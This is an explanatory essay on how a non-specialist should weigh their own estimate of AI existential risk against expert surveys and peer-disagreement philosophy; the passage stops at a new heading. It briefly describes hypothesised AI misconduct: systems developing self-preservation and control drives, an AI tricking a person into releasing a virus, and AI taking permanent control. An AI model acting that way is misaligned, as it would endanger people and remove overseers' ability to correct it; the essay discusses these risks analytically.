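# Disagreeing with Experts about Existential Risk: How Much a Non-Specialist's Own Judgement Should Count

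## What it means to compare one's own risk estimate with the experts'

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. None of them has yet caused such a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, and experts' estimates differ widely. A non-specialist who reads their work often arrives at another estimate. How much weight that estimate should get against theirs is a question in the epistemology of disagreement, the branch of philosophy about what to believe when other people with much the same evidence reach a different conclusion from one's own. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have also studied the question through experiments and tournaments.

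Many people first faced this question in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anyone who then started reading about the subject had to decide how much weight to give estimates like Hubinger's.

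### One person, two estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has two estimates of the existential threat from AI. In June 2024, answering questions at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, he put it at more than 50%. He added that he does not usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that a figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20%.

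The figure above 50% is Hinton's *independent impression*, the credence a person would have from the arguments and evidence alone, setting aside what others believe. The 10 to 20% is an *all-things-considered credence*, which also counts other people's beliefs as evidence. EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site, traces the idea to 2008, when the blog commenter Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted phrase for what each person thought before factoring in others' beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who is now among the most pessimistic people in the field, suggested "independent impression".

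An independent impression, despite its name, may owe a great deal to other people. In Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021), other people's reasons may shape the impression, as far as one knows them, but the mere fact that they hold their view may not. Hinton, for example, disagrees with Yann LeCun, a fellow pioneer of neural networks. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that some people put the risk below 1%, and that LeCun thinks humans will stay in control because they will build the machines to be obedient. If Hinton came to find that argument partly convincing, his independent impression of the risk would fall. If he found it no more convincing than before, but considered that LeCun is a very able scientist who has thought about the matter and is unworried, only his all-things-considered credence should fall.

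*Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, describes someone who judges that a claim is true, learns that most experts disagree, and accepts that the experts are probably right. The claim may still seem right to that person, who cannot see what is wrong with the original reasoning. This is not irrational, and the paper argues that such leftover inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

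Hinton's wording does not match the two definitions exactly. He says he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50%, which could mean that he believes the higher number and only quotes the lower one in public. His later remarks better fit the other reading, in which he gives the lower number because he treats other people's confidence as evidence. Asked in the 2025 interview to bet on whether LeCun or Yudkowsky was right, he said that he did not know and would bet on something in between. In October 2026, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he was still giving 10 to 20%.

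It matters a good deal which of Hinton's two figures someone passes on. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the "more than 50 percent". Someone who reads that page will get quite a different idea of what Hinton thinks from someone who reads the lower figure in a newspaper, though both quotations are accurate. The lower figure can also mislead if someone averages it with another expert's estimate, such as LeCun's, taken here as 1%. Averaging that with Hinton's own impression, say 50%, gives about 25%. Using his adjusted figure instead, say 15%, gives 8%, but this counts LeCun's opinion twice, because Hinton's adjusted figure already takes it into account.

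In practice people cannot separate the two credences cleanly. The economist Robin Hanson welcomed the distinction in 2009 and asked where a fact looked up in an encyclopedia belongs, since the reader has in a way checked it but has also taken somebody's word for it. A commenter on Aird's post doubted that anyone can keep the two apart for long. Someone who spends hours reading about AI risk will come across a fair number of other people's conclusions along with their arguments, and those conclusions will influence what the reader thinks. People therefore have to estimate their independent impression, with some error, by asking questions such as "What would I think if I had never heard what Hinton thinks?"

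### What the numbers are about, and who holds them

A *credence* is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. Someone with a credence of 25% in rain tomorrow thinks rain is as likely as drawing a spade from a shuffled pack. A credence does not measure how firmly the person holds it. Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while the public hears it as something like a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. In July 2025 an interviewer suggested to Hinton that he put the chance of catastrophe within 20 years at about 20%. He agreed, "more or less", and said that all such numbers were gut feelings, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). A gut feeling of 20% is still a credence, but a good argument ought to be able to shift it quite far.

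Two probability estimates conflict only if they are about the same event. *Existential risk* covers more than extinction. It includes a permanent worldwide tyranny, but not a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom *If Anyone Builds It* also quotes, gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that time. Someone who puts the wider outcome at 45% agrees with Christiano almost exactly, but would seem to disagree sharply if they saw only his 20%. Estimates also differ in the time they cover (Hubinger's is for one decade, Hinton's 20% was for two) and in their assumptions about how people will respond, which is why the same website objects to single numbers. A high estimate may reflect a belief that the world cannot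 prevent a catastrophe, or that it could but won't. A surprising share of apparent disagreement may disappear once these differences are accounted for, before anyone has to decide whom to trust.

When people disagree, it matters whether one of them is more likely to be right. An *epistemic peer* is someone about as likely as oneself to be right on a given question, as two radiologists with the same training and similar error rates are when they read the same scan. An *epistemic superior* is someone more likely to be right, as a structural engineer is when a homeowner wonders whether a wall holds up the roof. Both depend on the question. The engineer has no such advantage in judging whether the family will like the room without the wall. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio, and an outsider has good reason to treat them as each other's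 peers on how neural networks work. It is much less clear whether they are peers on the survival of humanity, and the prize may not be evidence about that at all.

*Deference* means adopting another person's belief, wholly or in part, because that person holds it. A patient who thinks an operation has a 90% chance of success because the surgeon gave that figure is deferring. A patient who goes from 50% to 70% on the surgeon's word is partly deferring. If the surgeon shows the patient the scans and the patient comes to see why the operation should work, the patient has less need to defer.

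### Two meanings of "calibrate"

People who worry that their estimate is too far from the experts' often say they want to calibrate it. "Calibrate" has two meanings here, and advice that suits one can be useless for the other.

In forecasting, calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, one collects all the forecasts a person made at 10% and counts how many of those events occurred. With a hundred such forecasts, a well-calibrated person should see about ten, give or take three or so by luck. The check needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and conceded in the conversation that Digital Watch transcribed that he had been wrong by about a factor of three. That miss is a reason to treat his timings with care, but one forecast is far too few to measure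 his calibration.

In everyday speech, calibrating an estimate "against the experts" means moving it towards theirs, which is deference. The resulting agreement gives accurate probabilities only if the experts' own probabilities are accurate.

Nobody can carry out the forecasting check directly for extinction. There is only one humanity, so there will never be a hundred cases to count, and if extinction happens no one will be left to score the forecasts. Survival is only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person gives an existential catastrophe this century a 40% chance and another gives it 5%. If the century passes safely, the first had put 60% on that outcome and the second 95%. After a wait of several decades, the evidence then favours the lower estimate by 95 to 60, or less than 1.6 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 8 to 1, but no one could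 collect that evidence after an extinction. (Some existential catastrophes would leave survivors, who could in principle compare the estimates with the outcome.) Researchers can instead score people on other questions with shorter horizons and hope that the skill carries over.

Hinton has made the same point less formally. When a BBC interviewer asked in September 2026 about a risk of more than 10% within a decade, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one, because humans have never before made beings that may soon be smarter than they are. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. These remarks are in slight tension, because anyone who rules out 1% has made some sort of estimate. They are consistent if he means that ignorance makes extreme confidence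 hard to justify in either direction. News.at reports that he places himself between deniers who say zero and prophets of doom who say 99%. That position may well be sound, but it rules out only the extremes, so it doesn't help someone choose between 5% and 40%.

### A reader at 40% and a panel at 5%

The example reader is a non-specialist who has spent about 100 hours on books, papers and long arguments about AI, from all sides, and now estimates a 40% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. A panel of experts has answered the same question, with a median of 5%, which matches the median in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 40% is an independent impression, or as near to one as the reader can get. A hundred hours is a lot of time for a private person to spend on the subject, but it is only about a twentieth of a researcher's working year.

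The reader's estimate of 40% is eight times the panel's median of 5%, and no difference in definitions explains the gap. But that median means that at least half the panel answered 5% or more, and some members may well have answered 40% themselves.

The reader will probably ask, "Have I read enough to disagree?" That question combines three separate ones, and more reading helps much more with some of them than with others.

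One question is whether the reader's judgement is reliable, meaning whether people who read this sort of material and reason about it in this way tend to end up near the truth. Someone can have reason to doubt this without any outcome to check against. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* is a post by a doctoral student who researches how likely these risks are, and so has spent well over 100 hours on the subject. The student reports that their own view kept changing with whatever they were reading. If the example reader would have arrived at 15% after reading the same books in a different order, their 40% estimate depends largely on the order.

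Another question is whether the judgement adds anything to what the experts already know. Even a reliable judgement can add almost nothing. If the reader has understood the standard arguments well, and the panel knows the same arguments, the 40% is roughly one more vote on familiar material, which barely changes the median of a large panel. Someone with less reliable judgement may still have useful information. A night nurse may be a poor diagnostician but have seen a symptom that never reached the chart, and a sensible specialist will want to hear about it. A reader who works for a company that makes DNA to order might be in the nurse's position. They know from their job, not from the 100 hours, how carefully such companies check what customers ask for. Those checks affect how easily AI could help someone build a virus, and few AI researchers have seen them from the inside.

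The last question is whether the reader should end up believing 40%, 5%, or something between. The answer depends on the answers to the other two questions and on how reliable the panel is, and a formula can express this by giving the reader's own judgement a weight. Experts face this question too. Hinton has better grounds than almost anyone for trusting his own view of neural networks, and he still lowered his estimate from above 50% to 10 to 20%. It does not follow that a non-specialist must go further and adopt the experts' estimate. The doctoral student tried to do this but could not work out who the real experts were. Safety researchers know the arguments best but chose the field because they were already worried, while many other AI researchers dismiss arguments they do not seem to have considered. The student's estimate of the chance of permanent catastrophe if AI reaches human level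 ranged from 0.1% to 95%.

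## Who the experts on existential risk are and what they estimate

The doctoral student who tried to adopt the experts' estimate of AI risk got stuck deciding who the experts were. AI researchers, AI safety researchers and professional forecasters could all qualify. Typical estimates from recent surveys range from about 2% to 25%, partly because the groups answered different questions. Whether the example reader's 40% looks extreme or ordinary depends on which group it is compared with.

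### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defines an expert on a subject as someone who has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial number of truths about the subject and be able to use them to answer new questions correctly. Goldman distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise, which may be undeserved. For example, a tax adviser whom the whole town consults, but who gets the law wrong when an inheritance is unusual, is an expert only by reputation.

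In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann objects that someone could satisfy a definition of this kind without having any expertise. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who immediately answers all his questions. Max can form a true belief about almost any mathematical question, but he is clearly not a mathematician. Goldman could reply that asking a friend is not the sort of skill the definition requires. But that reply makes expertise depend on how a person reaches the answers, which is close to Grundmann's own view. He holds that experts have more evidence than most people, reason from it better, and are competent enough as a result.

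In a similar case from Grundmann, Jane believes everything in a reliable textbook but cannot draw any true conclusions of her own from the evidence in it, so she is not an expert either. After 100 hours, the example reader may be fairly close to Jane's position.

Both philosophers add that knowing more than everybody else isn't enough to make someone an expert. Grundmann's example is Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who tried to read people's personalities from the shape of their skulls. Gall was never an expert on personality, however much he knew about skulls, because the shape of a skull doesn't reveal personality. Similarly, the people who have studied existential risk longest know the arguments far better than anyone else, but it is possible that none of them can estimate the probability well.

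In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when people can acquire that kind of skill. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who make good decisions quickly. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person notices reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have practised in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback.

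Nurses in intensive care for newborns can meet both conditions. They see many babies, infections have early signs, and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse's hunch was right. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics decades ahead do not meet them. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who checked his hunches about which patients would get typhoid by feeling their tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he spread the infection himself by not washing his hands.

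Existential risk falls far short of both conditions. Nobody has watched a series of civilisations build machines smarter than themselves, so nobody has had the chance to learn which signs come before a disaster. Forecasters also get no feedback, for the same reason that nobody can check forecasts of extinction for calibration. On Kahneman and Klein's account, experience alone therefore gives no one a trustworthy gut feeling about the probability, and this applies to both Evan Hubinger's high estimate and Yann LeCun's lack of worry.

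Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, similarly objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they become like religious arguments. This objection is fair against an estimate given without an argument. It is weaker against an argument with several steps, because people can test some of the steps even if they can never test the conclusion. Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others. Both points are reasons to divide the question into parts and look for experts on each.

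### Who knows about which part

In one common account of an AI catastrophe, AI systems become more capable than people, their developers fail to give them the intended goals, and the rest of society fails to stop the damage in time. Suppose someone gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Someone who agrees on the first two steps but thinks society has an 80% chance of failing gets about 38%.

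The whole gap between the panel and the example reader could therefore come from a disagreement about politics, on which AI researchers have no special authority. (The calculation leaves out other routes, such as a dictator who uses perfectly obedient AI to stay in power for good.)

AI researchers are the obvious experts on what AI systems can do and how they come to do it, but they have a much weaker record of predicting when AI will reach a given ability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in October 2023 when AI would manage each of 39 tasks. The respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, so in the 2040s at the earliest. By September 2026, AI was already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the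 Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, says he was similarly surprised. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", but that it might take only a few years.

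The wording of a question also shifted the researchers' dates by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the combined forecasts reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Anyone who relies on these researchers for a date has to choose between two answers almost 70 years apart. Still, researchers get better feedback on capabilities than on other parts of the question, because new systems come out every few months and people can see which predictions failed.

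AI safety researchers are the best candidates for experts on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. They run experiments on existing models to find out whether their methods work. But the main worry is about systems more capable than the people checking them, so the researchers have to extrapolate from these results. How far the results apply to such systems is one of the main questions dividing worried experts from unworried ones.

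Whether society would respond in time depends on governments, companies, armies and public health, which people who study arms control, industrial accidents or epidemics understand better than most programmers do. Judging the physical steps, such as making a virus, takes other experts. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that it was very easy to imagine a smarter and more strategic AI tricking a human into building a virus and releasing it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compared the laboratory work to building Lego without instructions, because the order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake ruins the whole thing.

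Larsen was talking about persuasion and Xing about laboratory work, so both could be right. Xing's training is a good reason to believe him about how hard the work is for people today, but a weaker reason to believe him about how hard it would be for a system much better at biology than any person.

Forecasting is a skill in itself. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, have had the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to questions about 2100.

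So no group is expert on the whole question, and a panel's 5% is the median estimate of people who each know one or two parts of it well. The reader has no advantage over them, because the reader has to judge the same parts and knows less about each one than some specialist does.

### What AI researchers estimated in 2023

The example panel's 5% estimate is the median from the survey by Grace and colleagues. They wrote to around 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778, about 15%, took part. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

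One version of the question was about the chance that future AI advances would cause this, with no time limit, and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years. A third version was about the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and the median was 10%.

Those answers are not quite consistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. The two groups' views probably differed less than medians of 5% and 10% suggest. People answer in round numbers, and 47% of those asked the wider question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about losing control. That small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The 5% is best read as "somewhere around 5 or 10%".

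The hundred-year version closely matches the example reader's question. Of the researchers who answered it, 41% gave at least 10%, so the reader's 40% is well above the middle of this group, but it would not be an extreme outlier. *Views on AI Existential Risk* (a 2026 paper described below) reports a mean of 16.2% for the version with no time limit. The 53% who answered below 10% contributed at most 5.3 points to that mean, so the others must have averaged at least 23%, and quite a few must have gone much higher.

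The researchers gave these answers in 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since done things they did not expect for decades. AI Impacts, the Berkeley group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024. But its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, still lists the 2024 results as coming soon.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a smaller, more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The 30% is the share of researchers who chose "very plausible", a phrase they could choose for a risk they put at 5% or at 50%, so it shouldn't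 be compared with the reader's 40%.

### What a mixed panel estimated in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives more up-to-date probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel, in which leading AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists answer a new set of questions every month. This mix of experts suits a question with several parts better than a sample of AI researchers alone. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions separately.

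The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The estimates come from the ninth set of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

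These two figures are conditional, so an expert's overall estimate also depends on how likely they think each kind of progress is. Someone who agreed with both medians and thought the two cases equally likely would estimate 6% overall. This is close to the 5% from 2023, but partly by coincidence, because the events are different.

LEAP's definition includes an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 15% of humanity, even if the survivors rebuild. It leaves out a future in which AI systems take permanent control and kill hardly anyone, although that would be an existential catastrophe. The example reader therefore has to split the 40% before comparing it with either LEAP figure. If 12 of the 40 points are for extinction or mass death and 28 are for a loss of control that kills hardly anyone, the reader has to add to the 12 the chance of disasters that humanity recovers from, and might reach 15%. This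 reader would disagree only mildly with LEAP's 10% for rapid progress. A reader whose 40 points are all for extinction would disagree with the panel very strongly.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Their written explanations suggest that a key disagreement was whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

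Estimates can change greatly with the amount of harm that experts are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged that, if the world carries on as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, meaning something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025 alone, so five such years would come to about $100 billion. A reader who saw only a headline about experts expecting catastrophe could easily take these results as support for the 40% figure, but they include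 harms far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

### What AI safety leaders estimated in 2026

The highest of these expert estimates comes from people who work on existential risk for a living. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

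The example reader's estimate of 40% is above this group's median but would not be unusual, since at least a quarter of the group gave 50% or more. The two questions don't match exactly, however. The summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war, which would make the answers higher than for AI alone. It also stopped at 2100, about 25 years before the end of the reader's century, which would make them lower.

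For a world of rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of the total catastrophic risk to AI and the rest to other causes. If the safety leaders divided their 25% the same way, their estimate for AI alone would be roughly 17%, though people who chose to work on AI safety probably attribute a larger share to AI.

The attendees also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw disempowerment as most of the danger, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans were around.

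Part of the gap between these leaders and other experts may come from different forecasts of AI capabilities. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts when most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms leading professionals in all desk-based occupations. They gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The safety leaders' date was 17 years earlier, even though their target was harder in one respect, since it included manual jobs. Within the summit group, attendees who expected powerful AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates explain only a little of their disagreement.

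| Group and date | Outcome | Median | The reader's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% | Far above the median, on nearly the same question |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Comparable only after the reader separates mass death from other outcomes |
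| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Inside the middle half of answers |

### Whether sceptical experts know the arguments

If AI researchers give low estimates because they have never studied the case for worry, the example reader has less reason to move towards those estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out whether this is the reason. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers.

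Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. The same was true of 58% for *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in Field's results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

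Some respondents agreed with an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, but just over half agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the concept predicts. Some were also unfamiliar with technical terms from machine learning itself, and about 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in the theory of how machines learn from data.

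Respondents who knew the safety terms were somewhat less sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlations between familiarity with three safety concepts and agreement with three sceptical statements are weak, ranging from −0.10 to −0.30, although Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. At −0.30, differences in familiarity account for about 9% of the variation in agreement. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of the whole sample thought they should. The safety researchers know the terms and are mostly worried, so they alone may account for much of the correlation.

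Even this weak link has two possible explanations. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, sceptics who studied it would become more worried, and their present low estimates should count for less. The link could also arise because people who find an argument weak on first hearing have little reason to learn its terms, so the people who do learn them are those who were already half convinced. Similarly, astrologers know the terms of astrology far better than astronomers do, and few people would count that as evidence for astrology.

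An experiment could separate the two, and Field included a small one. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a short passage, which Field chose at random from four. Three were warnings about technology, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

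That result does not show that sceptics would stay sceptical if they knew the arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and a researcher with a settled view of their own subject would probably need longer to change it, whichever side was right.

Each camp suspects the other of ignorance. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They may be right about much of the public, but misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the concerns of Field's safety researchers, who were only slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts than their colleagues.

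### Who joins the field and who answers the survey

The people in these samples were not selected at random. Imagine that 1,000 equally sensible students read the case for AI risk, and 600 of them put the risk at 2%, 250 at 10% and 150 at 30%. Suppose the more worried students are more likely to go into AI safety, so that one in 100 of those at 2% joins the field, one in 25 of those at 10%, and one in five of those at 30%. The field then gains 6, 10 and 30 people from the three groups. Without anyone having reasoned badly, the median estimate is 30% among those who joined and 2% among all 1,000 students.

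This selection effect makes the summit's median of 25% weaker evidence than it looks. Some critics of the summit survey added that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas. Selection also affects other AI researchers, but in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks AI has a 40% chance of ruining the future is less likely to spend a career making it more powerful, although a few people do so despite being worried, and Hinton did so for decades before he became worried.

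Audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used a version of the 2023 question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. Someone who attends such events could come away thinking that 40% is a moderate view because it is moderate among the people there.

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and if they were much less concerned than those who did, the true median could be well below 5%. AI Impacts has replied that its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and that it paid respondents, which should attract people with no strong views. It also points out that about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions on extinction.

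Some groups did respond less often than others, but this affected the results in both directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less, and they gave higher estimates of risk.

Other critics suspect that people who write 5% really mean something far smaller. Some evidence from the public supports this. In one study, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts answers that a researcher who had a tiny fraction of a percent in mind would have typed 0 or 1. That is reasonable, but AI Impacts has not tested whether researchers would also lower their 5% estimates after seeing such examples.

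The strongest part of the reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The subject had come up in conversation a few times at most for them, so it is very unlikely that they filled in the survey because they were worried about extinction. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These results make it unlikely that the headline figure came from alarmed researchers being more likely to respond.

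The same fact weakens the 5% as expert testimony. Some of the people behind it know a great deal about AI but had hardly considered whether it could end in catastrophe. The example reader, with 100 hours of reading, has almost certainly spent more time on the arguments about that than they had.

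## How far disagreement with equals and superiors should move a belief

It is hard to say whether the AI researchers behind the panel's 5% are the example reader's superiors on existential risk or closer to equals. Philosophers developed most of their answers about how far disagreement should move a belief by studying disagreements between equals, which are simpler, and then extended those answers to superiors.

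### Two answers to one restaurant bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes five friends who finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other becomes just as confident that it is $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Neither is especially tired tonight or has drunk more wine than the other.

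Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider the two answers about equally likely. The argument has four steps:

1. Before the bill arrived, the diner would have said that if the two got different answers, either of them was as likely to be right as the other.
2. Since then, the diner has done a calculation that seems right and has heard that the friend got something else.
3. The diner knew in advance that the calculation would seem right, and the friend's seems right to the friend, so this favours neither answer.
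4. The diner therefore has no reason to drop the earlier opinion that they are equally likely to be right.

The *equal weight view* holds that when you disagree with someone you consider an equally good judge, you should give their opinion as much weight as your own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends this view with an example. Two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races judge a long series of them, without ever learning the official results. Suppose one of them were entitled to 70% confidence in their own answer whenever the two disagreed. After 100 disagreements, this person could conclude that they had been right about 70 times and the friend about 30, and so were clearly the better judge. But they have only compared the friend's answers with their own, which cannot show who is better.

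Giving a peer's opinion equal weight can leave a person more confident than the average of the two opinions. Christensen gives the example of someone who is 92% confident of a claim and learns that an equally good judge has separately reached 91%. The average is 91.5%, but the other judge's answer is a sign that neither of them has made a mistake, so the person should become more than 92% confident.

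The argument relies on the *independence principle*, which Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* states and defends. Under this principle, people deciding how much someone else's opinion on a question should count must not rely on the reasoning behind their own opinion. This rules out replies like "It's $43, so my friend must have made a mistake", which would let an amateur dismiss an entire field of experts.

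Under this principle, the example reader cannot argue that AI is obviously very dangerous and that a researcher who says 5% cannot have understood the problem. The reader may still point out that some of the surveyed researchers had thought very little about the subject, since that would count against a high estimate as well as a low one. But the reader has to apply the same scrutiny to themselves, and they have only a hundred hours of reading and no training in machine learning.

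Sometimes a person can keep their belief despite disagreement without breaking the principle. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could reasonably stay with $43. According to Christensen, this is because the diner has checked the answer against the total, a much more reliable method than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently has not.

Feeling sure of a belief would not be enough to justify holding on to it when an equal disagrees. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, in which people have to add up three numbers on a ticket to see whether it has won. Someone adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket, finds no match, and is almost certain that it lost. If the friend then adds them up and gets the winning number, the first person should become far less confident, because one of them has made an ordinary arithmetic mistake and it could be either.

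People on both sides of the AI debate tend to treat the other side's risk estimate as absurd, like a $450 answer for one person's share of a restaurant bill. Elga suggests that people who disagree ask what chance they would have given themselves, before working on the problem, of being right if the other person's answer seemed absurd. For restaurant bills, that chance is very high. For existential risk, nobody has a track record to base it on, and each side usually finds the other's estimate absurd, so the reaction favours neither.

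### Whether the original evidence still counts

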